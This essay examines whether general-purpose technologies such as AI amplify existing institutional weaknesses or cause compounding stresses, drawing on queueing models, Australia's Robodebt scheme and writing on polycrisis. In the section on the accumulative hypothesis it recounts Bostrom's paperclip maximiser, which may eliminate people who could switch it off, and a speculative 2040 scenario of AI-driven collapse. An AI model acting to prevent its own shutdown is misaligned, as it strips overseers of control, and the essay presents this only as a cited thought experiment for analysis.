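# Whether general-purpose technologies amplify existing fragilities in institutions, and how to test such claims

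## What is being claimed about technologies and fragile institutions

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Others are printing, mechanical power and the internet, and many writers now include artificial intelligence. Such a technology reaches courts, schools, newspapers, benefits offices and election authorities, whether or not they are equipped to handle it.

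Writers disagree about how general-purpose technologies affect fragile institutions. Some hold that a technology magnifies existing weaknesses. Others hold that it creates several separate pressures, which make one another worse until institutions fail. Still others expect the effects to arrive slowly and sector by sector, leaving time to adjust. These positions are easy to confuse because people use "amplify", "accumulate" and "cascade" almost interchangeably, but different evidence would count against each.

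### Why one technology can strain many institutions

The concept of a general-purpose technology comes from the economics of growth. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995, defines such technologies by three traits: they spread to most sectors, they have room to keep improving, and they make invention more productive in the industries that adopt them. Electricity qualifies because it spread to nearly every trade, became cheaper and better, and let factory owners rethink the factory. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts that factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired and trained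 workers.

This definition does not mention harm, and a technology could meet it while leaving every court and agency better off. But its three features do matter for public institutions. Because the technology is widely used, many institutions face the same change. Because it keeps improving, a fix that works this year may not work in five years. And because users keep finding new applications, an institution cannot list in advance the ways people will use the technology against it.

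The simplest way for one technology to strain many institutions is by reducing friction, meaning the effort, cost or skill needed to use a service. Friction limits how many people use the service. A legal complaint, a planning objection or a scientific manuscript used to take hours or weeks to write. Courts, planning offices and journals came to rely on that effort to limit demand, though they mostly did not choose it for that purpose. A tool that drafts all three documents in a minute lowers the same barrier for all three institutions, even though they may have no dealings with each other.

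### The basic terms

An institution is an organisation or set of rules that performs a public function, such as a court, a benefits agency, a journal or an electoral system. A stress is any change, sudden or slow, that makes the function harder to perform, such as more cases, less public trust or lost revenue.

Fragility is how much performance an institution loses for a given stress, judged from its condition before the stress arrives. To make a claim that could turn out false, a researcher has to measure fragility before the technology arrives, using something other than the damage, such as unfilled posts, the existing backlog, or months of cash in reserve. If "fragile" just means "lost a lot of performance when the technology came", then fragile institutions suffer more by definition, and data can't test the claim.

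Slack is the spare staff, time, money or legal room that an institution can use when demand rises. A lack of slack is a common cause of fragility, but not the only one. An agency with plenty of staff is still fragile if they all depend on one ageing database.

Resilience is a wider idea than fragility because it includes what happens after the shock. The US Department of Homeland Security defines it as the "ability to resist, absorb, recover from or successfully adapt to adversity". Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* adopts this definition for power, water and transport systems. Two agencies that each lose a third of their output in the same surge of claims are equally fragile, but if one is back to normal in a month and the other never recovers, the first is more resilient.

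Lewis and Petit also give the traditional breakdown of risk into a hazard, the vulnerability of whatever it strikes, and the consequences. This fits the present subject fairly well if the technology is the hazard, an institution's prior fragility is the vulnerability, and its lost performance is the consequence, but how the three combine is an open question.

### Amplification

Amplification means that the same exposure to a technology does more harm where fragility was already higher. In one line of algebra:

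harm = a + bT + cF + dTF

Here T is the institution's exposure to the technology and F is its prior fragility. The constant a is the harm when both are zero. The coefficient b is the harm that one unit of exposure does to an institution with no fragility, and c is the harm that one unit of fragility does without the technology. The coefficient d is the extra harm that a unit of exposure does for each unit of fragility. One more unit of exposure therefore adds b + dF to the harm, and amplification means that d is greater than zero.

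In this example, there are two invented courts, and harm is the average delay per case in weeks, with a = 10, b = 2, c = 5 and d = 3. The well-staffed court has F = 0 and the short-staffed court has F = 2. Exposure then rises from 0 to 4. The last row of the table shows the short-staffed court again, but without amplification.

| | Delay before (T = 0) | Delay after (T = 4) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
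| Well-staffed court | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Short-staffed court, d = 3 | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Short-staffed court, d = 0 | 20 | 28 | 8 |

In the last row, there is no amplification, but the short-staffed court still ends up ten weeks slower than the well-staffed one because it started ten weeks slower. An observer who saw the courts only after the technology arrived might well blame the technology for exposing the weaker court's problems. That gap reflects c, not d. Telling c and d apart takes at least four numbers, one for each court before the technology arrived and one for each court after.

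The coefficient b can also be negative. With b = −2 and d = 3, each unit of exposure takes two weeks off the delay in the well-staffed court and adds four weeks in the short-staffed one. So a technology can help sound institutions, harm weak ones, and do little harm on average.

### Accumulation and compounding

The other two claims concern several stresses that act on one institution. Call two of them S1 and S2. Accumulation means that the stresses add up, with each contributing the harm that it would have done alone:

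harm = a + bS1 + cS2

Compounding means that together they do more harm than that sum. The algebra is the same as for amplification, with the two stresses in place of T and F:

harm = a + bS1 + cS2 + dS1S2

and again the claim is that d is above zero.

Suppose a journal takes 10 weeks to decide on a manuscript. A surge in submissions alone would add 6 weeks, and a loss of willing reviewers alone would add 9. If the two delays simply add up, authors wait 10 + 6 + 9 = 25 weeks. If authors wait 40 weeks instead, the extra 15 weeks come from the two stresses compounding each other. Calculating this requires the waiting time with neither stress (10 weeks), with only the surge (16), with only the reviewer loss (19) and with both (40), which gives 40 − 16 − 19 + 10 = 15. Adding the separate delays is only one possible null model (the combined effect to expect if the stresses do not interact), and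 a different one can change the conclusion.

A large harm is not evidence of compounding, because five unrelated stresses that each add 6 weeks would also bring the journal to 40 weeks. The value of d can also be negative. An agency that loses the public's trust may receive fewer applications, which would ease its backlog, and the two stresses together would then do less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

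The simplest reason stresses would compound is that institutions have limited slack. A benefits office that can process 100 claims a day and receives 80 can cope if claims rise by 15, or if it loses staff who handled 15 claims a day. If both happen, 95 claims arrive each day at an office that can process 85, and the backlog grows by 10 a day. Neither stress alone causes a backlog, so the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms, which is zero. Real institutions probably have many such limits, which the smooth product term in the equation roughly approximates.

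Compounding and amplification call for different evidence and remedies, even though they look alike in this example, where the loss of staff left the office more fragile when the extra claims came. Amplification concerns a weakness that existed before the technology, so testing for it requires comparing institutions that started in different condition. Compounding can ruin an institution that started in good condition, so the comparison must be between institutions under one stress, the other, both and neither. Amplification is a reason to repair the weakest institutions early, while compounding is a reason to remove any one of the stresses, because doing so reduces the harm by more than that stress would cause alone. A journal that won back its reviewers would go from 40 weeks to 16, a reduction of 24 weeks, although losing them would have added only 9 weeks on its own.

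The literature does not always use these terms as defined here. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* "accumulative", but it is a claim of compounding because the disruptions it describes make one another worse.

### Cascades and common causes

The discussion so far has considered institutions one at a time. A further ambiguity arises when several fail at about the same time, a problem that engineers who study infrastructure encountered long ago. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and a prolonged power crisis in California as signs of how closely infrastructure systems depend on one another.

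In a cascade, a failure in one institution causes a failure in another. Lewis and Petit describe an electricity substation that supplies a water company's pumping stations. If the substation fails, the pumps can stop even though nothing is wrong with them. A public-sector example would be a benefits agency that starts making bad decisions, which lead to more appeals than the appeals tribunal can handle.

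A common cause is one event or dependency that harms several institutions directly, without any of them harming the others. IADC's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, reproduces the key condition from an international standard, that the failures are "not consequences of each other". Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, gives the example of a collapsed bridge that blocks road traffic and shipping and cuts the gas, power and telephone lines.

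A common cause can act slowly. PreventionWeb's *Covid-19, climate change, armed conflicts* gives the example of an ageing population, which raises the cost of health care and shrinks the workforce. A common cause can also come from a shared supplier. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that when many applications rely on the same AI model, an attacker who finds one vulnerability can exploit it in all of them, much as the worms of the 2000s spread through computers that ran Microsoft Windows.

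A shared dependency can make institutions fail together much more often. Suppose two agencies each fail in one year out of ten. If the failures are independent, both agencies fail in the same year about once a century. If both run on the same software, and that software causes every failure, they fail together once a decade. A backup is likewise of little use if it fails at the same time as the system it backs up. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, warns in its standard vocabulary that common causes make redundancy less effective.

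A general-purpose technology reaches many institutions directly, so a common cause is the natural first guess when several of them deteriorate together. Claiming a cascade, in which one institution's failure spreads to others, requires more evidence. The failures should occur in sequence and follow lines of dependence, so an institution with no link to the first one to fail should escape. Under a common cause, even unconnected institutions deteriorate, and buffers between institutions don't help.

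A common cause can also disrupt many institutions without compounding. If twenty courts each lost eight weeks to the same technology, that would be a national problem even with d at zero. Engineers call compounding across organisations an escalating failure, in which trouble in one system worsens a disruption that began independently in another.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is over four questions. One is whether prior weakness makes the damage worse, which depends on the sign and size of d in the amplification equation. Another is whether combined stresses do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, which depends on the sign and size of d in the compounding equation. A person can consistently answer yes to either of these and no to the other.

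The equations don't include time, so they leave out whether institutions adapt quickly enough. In the courts example, the short-staffed court has a delay of 36 weeks at an exposure of 2. If exposure doubles and nothing else changes, the delay rises to 52 weeks. But if the court also fills its vacancies over the same period, so that F falls from 2 to 0, the delay drops to 18 weeks. People who expect slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through actual use, are confident largely because they think there will be time for such repairs, so they can accept that d is positive and still expect little lasting damage.

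The remaining question is whether investigators can identify fragility before an institution fails. Backlogs, vacancies and low reserves look like reasonable indicators, but an indicator is useful only if institutions that score badly on it later lose more performance than others under the same stress. If investigators can identify fragility only after a failure, they have no value of F to put into the equation, and any outcome will fit the amplification claim.

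## The view that technology magnifies strengths and weaknesses already there

On the amplification view, people use a technology to do more of what they already wanted to do and were able to do, so its effects vary between institutions. The same software can improve one agency and damage another. Philip Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, developed this argument for the internet and American politics. Kentaro Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, applied it to technology projects in poor countries. Toyama makes the clearer prediction, that the gap between strong and weak institutions will widen.

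### Existing forces

Agre thought the question of what effect the internet will have on politics had no answer, because parties, lobbyists and journalists all use it differently and nobody knows enough to add up the results. An analyst can instead look at one institution and ask what the people in it are already trying to achieve.

Agre starts from the premise that institutions are hard to change. Members of a legislature or a newspaper learn certain goals, develop skills in pursuing them, and have to coordinate with colleagues who do things the established way. They fit new tools into those routines and mostly don't use the ones that won't fit. Agre calls the combined effect of this activity a force. In his words, "the Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces", and the amplified forces may then change the institution.

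One of Agre's examples is close elections. Candidates compete for voters in the middle, and cheaper opinion research lets them target those voters more precisely, which pushes results closer to a tie. But when one party draws the boundaries of electoral districts, the same research helps it create safe seats. Agre thought the second effect was stronger in elections to Congress, where few districts were still competitive.

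Agre distinguished this model from the idea that computers entrench whoever is in charge. Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer had come close to that conclusion in a 1982 study of American local governments, which found that local politics shaped computer systems in ways that left the distribution of power unchanged. Agre left the outcome open. An institution is partly a truce between groups with different interests, and if a technology strengthens some groups more than others, the truce can break down. The institution may then collapse, split up or lose its work to a rival.

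Agre's forces are things that people are trying to do, not measures of fragility, so his argument does not imply that weak institutions suffer most. A well-funded and competent legislature could still break down if the internet strengthened its factions.

### Capacity and intent

Toyama's view is closer to the claim about fragility. He argues that technology multiplies people's ability to do whatever they want to do. The rival assumption is that technology adds a fixed benefit wherever it is used, in which case giving computers to the poor would help them catch up with the rich. His 2015 book *Geek Heresy* presents the argument at greater length.

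A technology that increases every institution's capacity by the same factor widens the difference between strong and weak institutions but leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose one clinic can treat 10 patients an hour and another only 2, and a new system doubles what each can do. The clinics now treat 20 and 4, so the difference has grown from 8 patients to 16, but the ratio is still five to one. Anyone who tests the prediction of a widening gap has to say in advance whether they mean the difference or the ratio.

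The ratio also grows if the strong get more out of each new technology than the weak do, and Toyama gives three reasons to expect this. First, richer people can afford better equipment, and companies design their products for them. Second, they have more education and better connections. Toyama imagines giving an academic and a poor farmer each an internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The academic would raise far more. Third, people differ in what they want to do with the technology. When a village gets a computer, the main users are young men who play games and watch films. Toyama adds that well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings on career advice either.

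His main field case is the telecentre, a room with internet-connected computers in a poor community, usually a village. Supporters expected telecentres to bring distance learning and telemedicine, and one paper suggested they could double village incomes. Some did well. A telecentre in southern India reported saving a farmer more than a hundred dollars by putting him in touch with a university expert, who rescued his okra crop. But most could not cover their running costs of roughly a hundred dollars a month, and many closed within months or years. Those that stayed open nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

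Toyama gives a similar example about television. In 1964, the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm hoped it would help transform schooling and farming in poor countries. Half of Indian households eventually had a set, but they mostly watched entertainment. The case closest to public institutions comes from Mark Warschauer's research on schools. Computers improved teaching in well-run schools with strong teachers, but had no effect or a negative one in schools struggling with the basics.

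All this is good evidence that equipment alone often achieves little, but weaker evidence that technology multiplies capacity, because comparing telecentres that survived with those that closed doesn't show how each village would have done without one. Toyama himself describes the telecentre research as limited in rigour and scale. Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply to Toyama, also questions what a high failure rate proves, since most projects in Silicon Valley fail too and a few big successes could outweigh the failures. Toyama's later conference abstract, *Technological Amplification in International Development*, maintains that technology projects with a meaningful social or economic impact on a large scale are extremely rare. It also calls the effect of mobile phones on global poverty and inequality an open question.

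If technology only multiplies capacity, an institution with no capacity gains nothing from it but is no worse off. Some other mechanism would have to explain why weak institutions suffer.

### How the same surge does unequal damage

The clearest such mechanism is a queue. In the simplest textbook model, the average time between a case's arrival and its decision is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

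Imagine two offices that can each decide 100 cases a week. One receives 50 and the other 80. A technology that makes applications easier to write then brings each of them 15 more. In a 40-hour week, the times are:

| Cases per week before | Average time before | Average time after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.4-fold |
| 80 | 2 hours | 8 hours | Fourfold |

The extra cases use up less than a third of the quiet office's spare capacity (from 50 to 35) but three quarters of the busy office's (from 20 to 5), so the gap widens as a ratio as well as a difference. Another five cases a week would bring the busy office to full capacity, where the formula no longer gives a finite average.

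Delays build up because several cases sometimes arrive together, or one takes unusually long, and an office with little slack needs a long time to catch up. If cases arrived at even intervals and each took the same time, an office able to handle 100 cases a week could receive 95 a week without a queue.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. One official decides one case at a time. Cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate below capacity, and decision times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are quick and a few take very long. Applicants never give up, and the official doesn't speed up under pressure or pick out the easy cases. The result is a long-run average. At 95 cases a week, the office would need months to reach the eight-hour average, so a two-week surge would add much less delay.

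If every case took the same time to decide but arrivals stayed random, the increases would be about 1.3-fold and 3.5-fold, so the pattern would remain. Changing other assumptions could matter more. For instance, if the busy office had to turn people away once the queue reached a certain length, the harm would show up as refusals, and the average delay would understate it.

The same formula can also give the opposite result, a narrowing gap. Suppose the technology brings no extra cases but lets each office decide 115 a week. The average time falls from 48 to 37 minutes in the quiet office and from two hours to 69 minutes in the busy one, so the weaker office gains more. Toyama would presumably answer that an overloaded office is the least likely to get the extra 15 cases a week out of new software, because somebody has to find time to install it and retrain the staff. That may well be right,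 but it is a claim about adoption and doesn't follow from the queueing formula.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in a different way, because the technology worked for the agency but harmed the public. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to claim back welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

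The legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the royal commission's report, which explains how the scheme identified overpayments. The department compared the income that people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered, often a whole year. If this average would have reduced the benefit for a fortnight, the system inferred an overpayment.

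A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she has no work, and correctly reports zero income for them. The system divides her A$13,000 by 26 and attributes A$500 of income to each fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. She owes nothing, because the law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

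Data-matching and averaging were both in use before Robodebt. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, officers had for years reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before raising a debt, and they used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the employer's figure stood unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. From September 2016, the department moved to sending 20,000 notices a week. It left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online, although pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

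The department had plenty of warning. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. A brief to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. In December 2016, the main umbrella body for welfare charities told the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunals struck down the method in many individual cases.

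The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated, and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Averaging continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful.

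Many of the weaknesses had little to do with computers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, that in-house lawyers get training in professional independence, and that frontline staff have better ways to report problems. Officers applying the same unlawful rule by hand to 20,000 files a year would have wronged far fewer people than a system that sent out that many notices every week. Automation also removed the officers who used to check each case, so it probably raised the rate of errors as well as the number of cases.

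Robodebt fits Agre's view well. The government wanted to recover debts and cut spending, and automation let it do so on a scale that manual reviews had never allowed. Robodebt is weaker evidence that fragile institutions suffer more, because it involves only one agency, without a comparison. The useful comparison would be an agency that automated its debt collection at about the same time but whose managers listened to its lawyers.

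If the amplification view is correct, the next system will again magnify any weaknesses left unrepaired. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks the reforms since the royal commission should be enough to prevent the kind of corrupt conduct it found. But Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm from automated decisions.

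### Is the view circular?

The amplification view may be able to explain any outcome, because somebody who looks hard enough after a failure will find an earlier weakness. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, but an equally thorough inquiry into an agency whose automation went smoothly would probably produce a long list too. Similarly, a supporter of the view can credit a telecentre's success to a capable manager, and can explain a failure under a capable manager by saying that the manager or the villagers lacked motivation. Agre uses opinion research to help explain why most electoral districts became less competitive, but he could also have used it to explain closer elections.

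Agre argues that the analyst has to survey the forces in an institution before predicting what a technology will do to it. He criticises another scholar, Hagen, for writing that technology amplifies "trends" without explaining what sort of thing a trend is. But Agre also concedes that where an institution has been stable for a long time, the forces may become visible only once it starts to change. This weakens his approach considerably, because long-stable institutions are often the ones people most want forecasts for.

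Toyama's theory is easier to test because researchers can record who has access to a technology and how much schooling they have before the first computer arrives. But motivation is much harder to measure independently of results, so a version of the theory that relies on it is close to circular.

The charge of circularity does not apply to the queue, because each office can record its load and capacity in advance and use the formula to predict how much slower it will get. The prediction would be wrong if the busy office slowed down no more than the quiet one. For other kinds of institution, the strength of the reply to the charge depends on the quality of the fragility measures taken beforehand.

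Robodebt is an intermediate case. The 2014 legal advice was on file before the scheme began, so anyone who read it could have predicted unlawful debts. But the advice concerned a flaw in one proposal, and an observer could not have used it to predict how the department would cope with any other new technology.

### New weaknesses and repaired ones

Technologies can also create new weaknesses or repair old ones. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for repair in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new errors when they copied a text by hand. Printers could issue many matching copies and correct known mistakes in the next edition, so scholars in different places could work from the same text and improve it.

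One of Agre's examples suggests that technology can also create new weaknesses, although he treats it as amplification. In common-law countries, appeal courts look for patterns across many separate decisions, which are informative only if the judges and lawyers reached them somewhat independently. Legal databases make it easier for everyone to follow the same conventional wisdom. Agre notes that lawyers have always talked to one another, so the danger is old. But if this check used to work and no longer does, the appeal court has in practice acquired a new weakness. Robodebt also created a new weakness by removing officers who had been one of the department's strengths.

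The usual defence is that such changes still happen through existing institutions. Agre accepts that writing had profound social consequences but attributes them to the way institutions took it up. Nautilus Institute's *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World* allows that something new can emerge later, once selective amplification has upset the balance of forces that held an institution together. This is plausible as history, but if magnified weaknesses, new weaknesses and repairs all count as amplification, the view no longer rules out any outcome.

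It seems better to accept the objection and narrow the claim to the interaction between exposure and fragility, which can exist even if the technology also changes how fragile an institution is. In the invented short-staffed court, where harm = 10 + 2T + 5F + 3TF, the technology raised the average delay from 20 weeks to 52. Suppose the same software also took over enough routine work to halve the court's fragility, from F = 2 to F = 1. The delay would then be 35 weeks, so the technology would have added 15 weeks instead of 32. Fragility would still magnify the harm at the same rate.

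## The view that stresses from one technology compound

On the compounding view, a technology can ruin even a sound institution by causing several stresses that worsen one another. In the most ambitious version of this claim, Kasirzadeh argues that AI could bring down civilisation through a long series of disruptions, none catastrophic on its own.

### The accumulative hypothesis

An existential risk is the possibility of an outcome that would kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most writers on AI have imagined this happening in one abrupt, large-scale event, a view Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. Her main example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine acquires resources to make more paperclips, and it may eliminate people because they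 could switch it off.

On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over the years and weaken society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a significant total. She allows for partial recoveries, with fragility still rising overall.

The two hypotheses also differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligence would be a single source of trouble that reached nearly every part of society, with nothing to check its growth. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each disturb a few parts of society, and these disturbances strengthen one another while society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

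The hypothesis is appealing largely because it connects researchers who worry about extinction with those who worry about harms such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. The two groups tend to work separately, but if Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that concern the second group are also early stages of an existential catastrophe.

She borrows her account of the process from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. It has four stages:

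1. **Perturbation.** Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. **Spread through a network.** Systems that depend on the model fail too, much as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades.
3. **Compounding or cascade.** One system's mistake becomes another's input and grows, or a disturbance travels round a loop and comes back larger.
4. **Transition.** Past a critical threshold, a small further push abruptly changes how the whole network behaves, as a glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

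The third stage combines two things that need separate evidence. A failure can travel down a long chain of institutions without growing at all.

Kasirzadeh applies the stages to three subsystems of global society. In the economic one, AI takes over routine mental work, and most of the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt, which widens inequality. In the political one, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. The military subsystem has a similar loop, in which military uses of AI influence the balance of power between states and the direction of further research. Changes in any of the three affect the others. For instance, political decisions about funding and regulation steer AI research.

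### The scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian states do, so people censor themselves.

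Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones have not replaced them. A universal basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.

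Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation had already destabilised, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Previously minor errors in AI systems become serious and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

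### Adding up to a limit

Several stresses can together cause an institution to collapse even if they don't interact. Suppose an institution fails at a load of 10, and a technology brings three stresses that each add 4. The institution can withstand any one stress, at a load of 4, or any two, at a load of 8, but it fails under all three because the load reaches 12.

The harm compounds here, as it did for the benefits office that ran out of slack. But the loads only accumulate, because each adds the same 4 whether or not the others are present. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence that the stresses make one another worse.

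Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, express the limit as a ratio of stress to coping capacity and define overload as a ratio above one. Here the ratio goes from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.2. They add the important condition that researchers have valid, independent measures of both stress and capacity.

Stresses interact only if they enlarge each other or if one of them reduces the institution's capacity. Suppose two stresses of 4 each grow to 6 when they occur together. The load is then 12, which exceeds the limit of 10, and the institution fails. If the stresses stay at 4 but the first lowers the limit to 7, the second takes the load to 8 and the institution also fails. Kasirzadeh's definition, which includes a gradual loss of resilience, is a claim that capacity falls in this way.

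The distinction matters for policy because removing one stress can relieve an institution more when stresses compound than when they add up. If three loads of 4 add up, removing one lowers the total from 12 to 8, which saves the institution but leaves it little spare capacity. Removing one of two stresses that have enlarged each other to a total of 12 lowers that total to 4.

A threshold also doesn't explain why a collapse would be permanent. With a simple limit of 10, the institution would start working again once the load fell to 8. Permanence requires hysteresis, which means that recovery takes stricter conditions than preventing the failure would have. A court that fails at 10 might lose its experienced staff and be unable to reopen until the load drops to 5, so removing one stress would no longer be enough. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, include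 hysteresis among the typical properties of global systems and think that a return to the previous state is often impossible. A collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if civilisation as a whole could not recover.

### Which steps need compounding

Most of the 2040 catastrophe could happen without compounding, as the table shows.

| Step in the scenario | What would be enough to cause it |
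|---|---|
| Power fails on three continents | One large attack |
| Weakened markets crash | Loads that add up to a threshold |
| The crash leads to riots | A cascade |
| Distrust delays recovery | Compounding |
| Minor AI errors become serious | Compounding |
| Conflicts grow into wars | A cascade |
| Civilisation never recovers | Hysteresis |

As with the three loads, the markets may crash only because earlier manipulation had used up most of their capacity to absorb losses and the blackout used up the rest.

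Distrust is a much better example of compounding. Suppose a blackout does 2 units of harm a day, and repairs take 5 days where people trust the authorities but 10 days where they don't. Distrust then raises the total harm from 10 units to 20. Distrust can't cause a blackout, so if it does no other damage in that period, the extra 10 units come entirely from the combination. The growing AI errors are similar, because Kasirzadeh attributes them partly to the volatile markets that the crisis creates.

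Some compounding also occurs in the years before the attack, but much of it is within a single stress. People who have fallen for one piece of manipulation become easier to manipulate again, and surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance. Kasirzadeh draws fewer links between different stresses. One is that political constraints block a basic income, which makes job losses more damaging.

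The choice of trigger also weakens the illustration. Kasirzadeh says that once systems are fragile enough, a modest disturbance could set off the collapse, but the trigger in the scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. That would be a disaster even in a world with full employment and reliable news, so the scenario doesn't show how much the decades of erosion contributed. A blackout that a healthy society could get through in a week would be a better trigger.

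### Tight coupling and polycrisis

The idea that small failures combine into large ones is much older than the debate about AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known case for it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of technologies such as nuclear power. He was concerned with systems whose parts interact in ways the operators don't expect (complexity) and in which trouble spreads before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents, because minor faults will coincide in a combination that nobody foresaw.

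Many public institutions are only loosely linked. An appeal against a benefits agency's wrong decision may take months to reach a tribunal, which gives officials time to notice the problem, though Robodebt showed that they may not use it. Kasirzadeh's examples of rapid spread, automated trading and power grids, come from networks that react in seconds. AI may well tighten the links between public institutions, for instance if one agency's software acts automatically on another's decisions, but the compounding view needs evidence that this is happening, which the example of power grids can't provide.

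Homer-Dixon and colleagues apply a similar argument to the whole world. They trace recent global crises, including the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–2009, to three long-term trends. Economic activity has grown enormously relative to natural resources, societies have become more closely connected, and their institutions and technologies have become more alike. Failures therefore spread further, and a fault in one place is likely to exist elsewhere. Managers also find highly connected systems harder to understand and control, so the ability to cope can fall just as stress rises.

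A general-purpose technology probably contributes to the second and third of these trends, since it connects institutions and gives them the same tools. But Homer-Dixon and colleagues point out that connections also help with repairs, because resources can flow in from nearby. For them, a key question is whether simultaneous stresses add or multiply, which is close to asking whether d in the compounding equation is zero.

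In later work, Lawrence and colleagues define a global "polycrisis" as crises in several global systems becoming causally entangled in ways that significantly damage humanity's prospects. Crises can become entangled in three ways: several systems may suffer from the same stress, a crisis in one may set off a crisis in another, or crises may feed back on one another. Engineers would call the first two a common cause and a cascade, and neither necessarily makes the total harm greater than the sum of the harms from each crisis.

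Their model of a single crisis combines a slow stress, such as rising inequality, with a fast trigger, such as a political uprising. They picture the system as a ball in a basin. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a smaller push can knock the ball out. Their diagram of the model has a multiplication sign between stress and trigger, which means that both are necessary and that the trigger multiplies the effect of the stress. Requiring both seems too strong, since a hard enough push would presumably knock the ball out of a deep basin. They also describe cases in which stress only has to accumulate past a threshold and the trigger is just its last increment, as when a little more warming tips part of the climate system into a new state.

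Lawrence and colleagues dislike the phrase "perfect storm", which Kasirzadeh uses for her scenario, because it suggests that the crises coincide by bad luck. Their objection is reasonable when one technology causes all the stresses, since we would expect those stresses to arrive at around the same time. But a common cause explains only why the stresses coincide, and doesn't show that they make one another worse.

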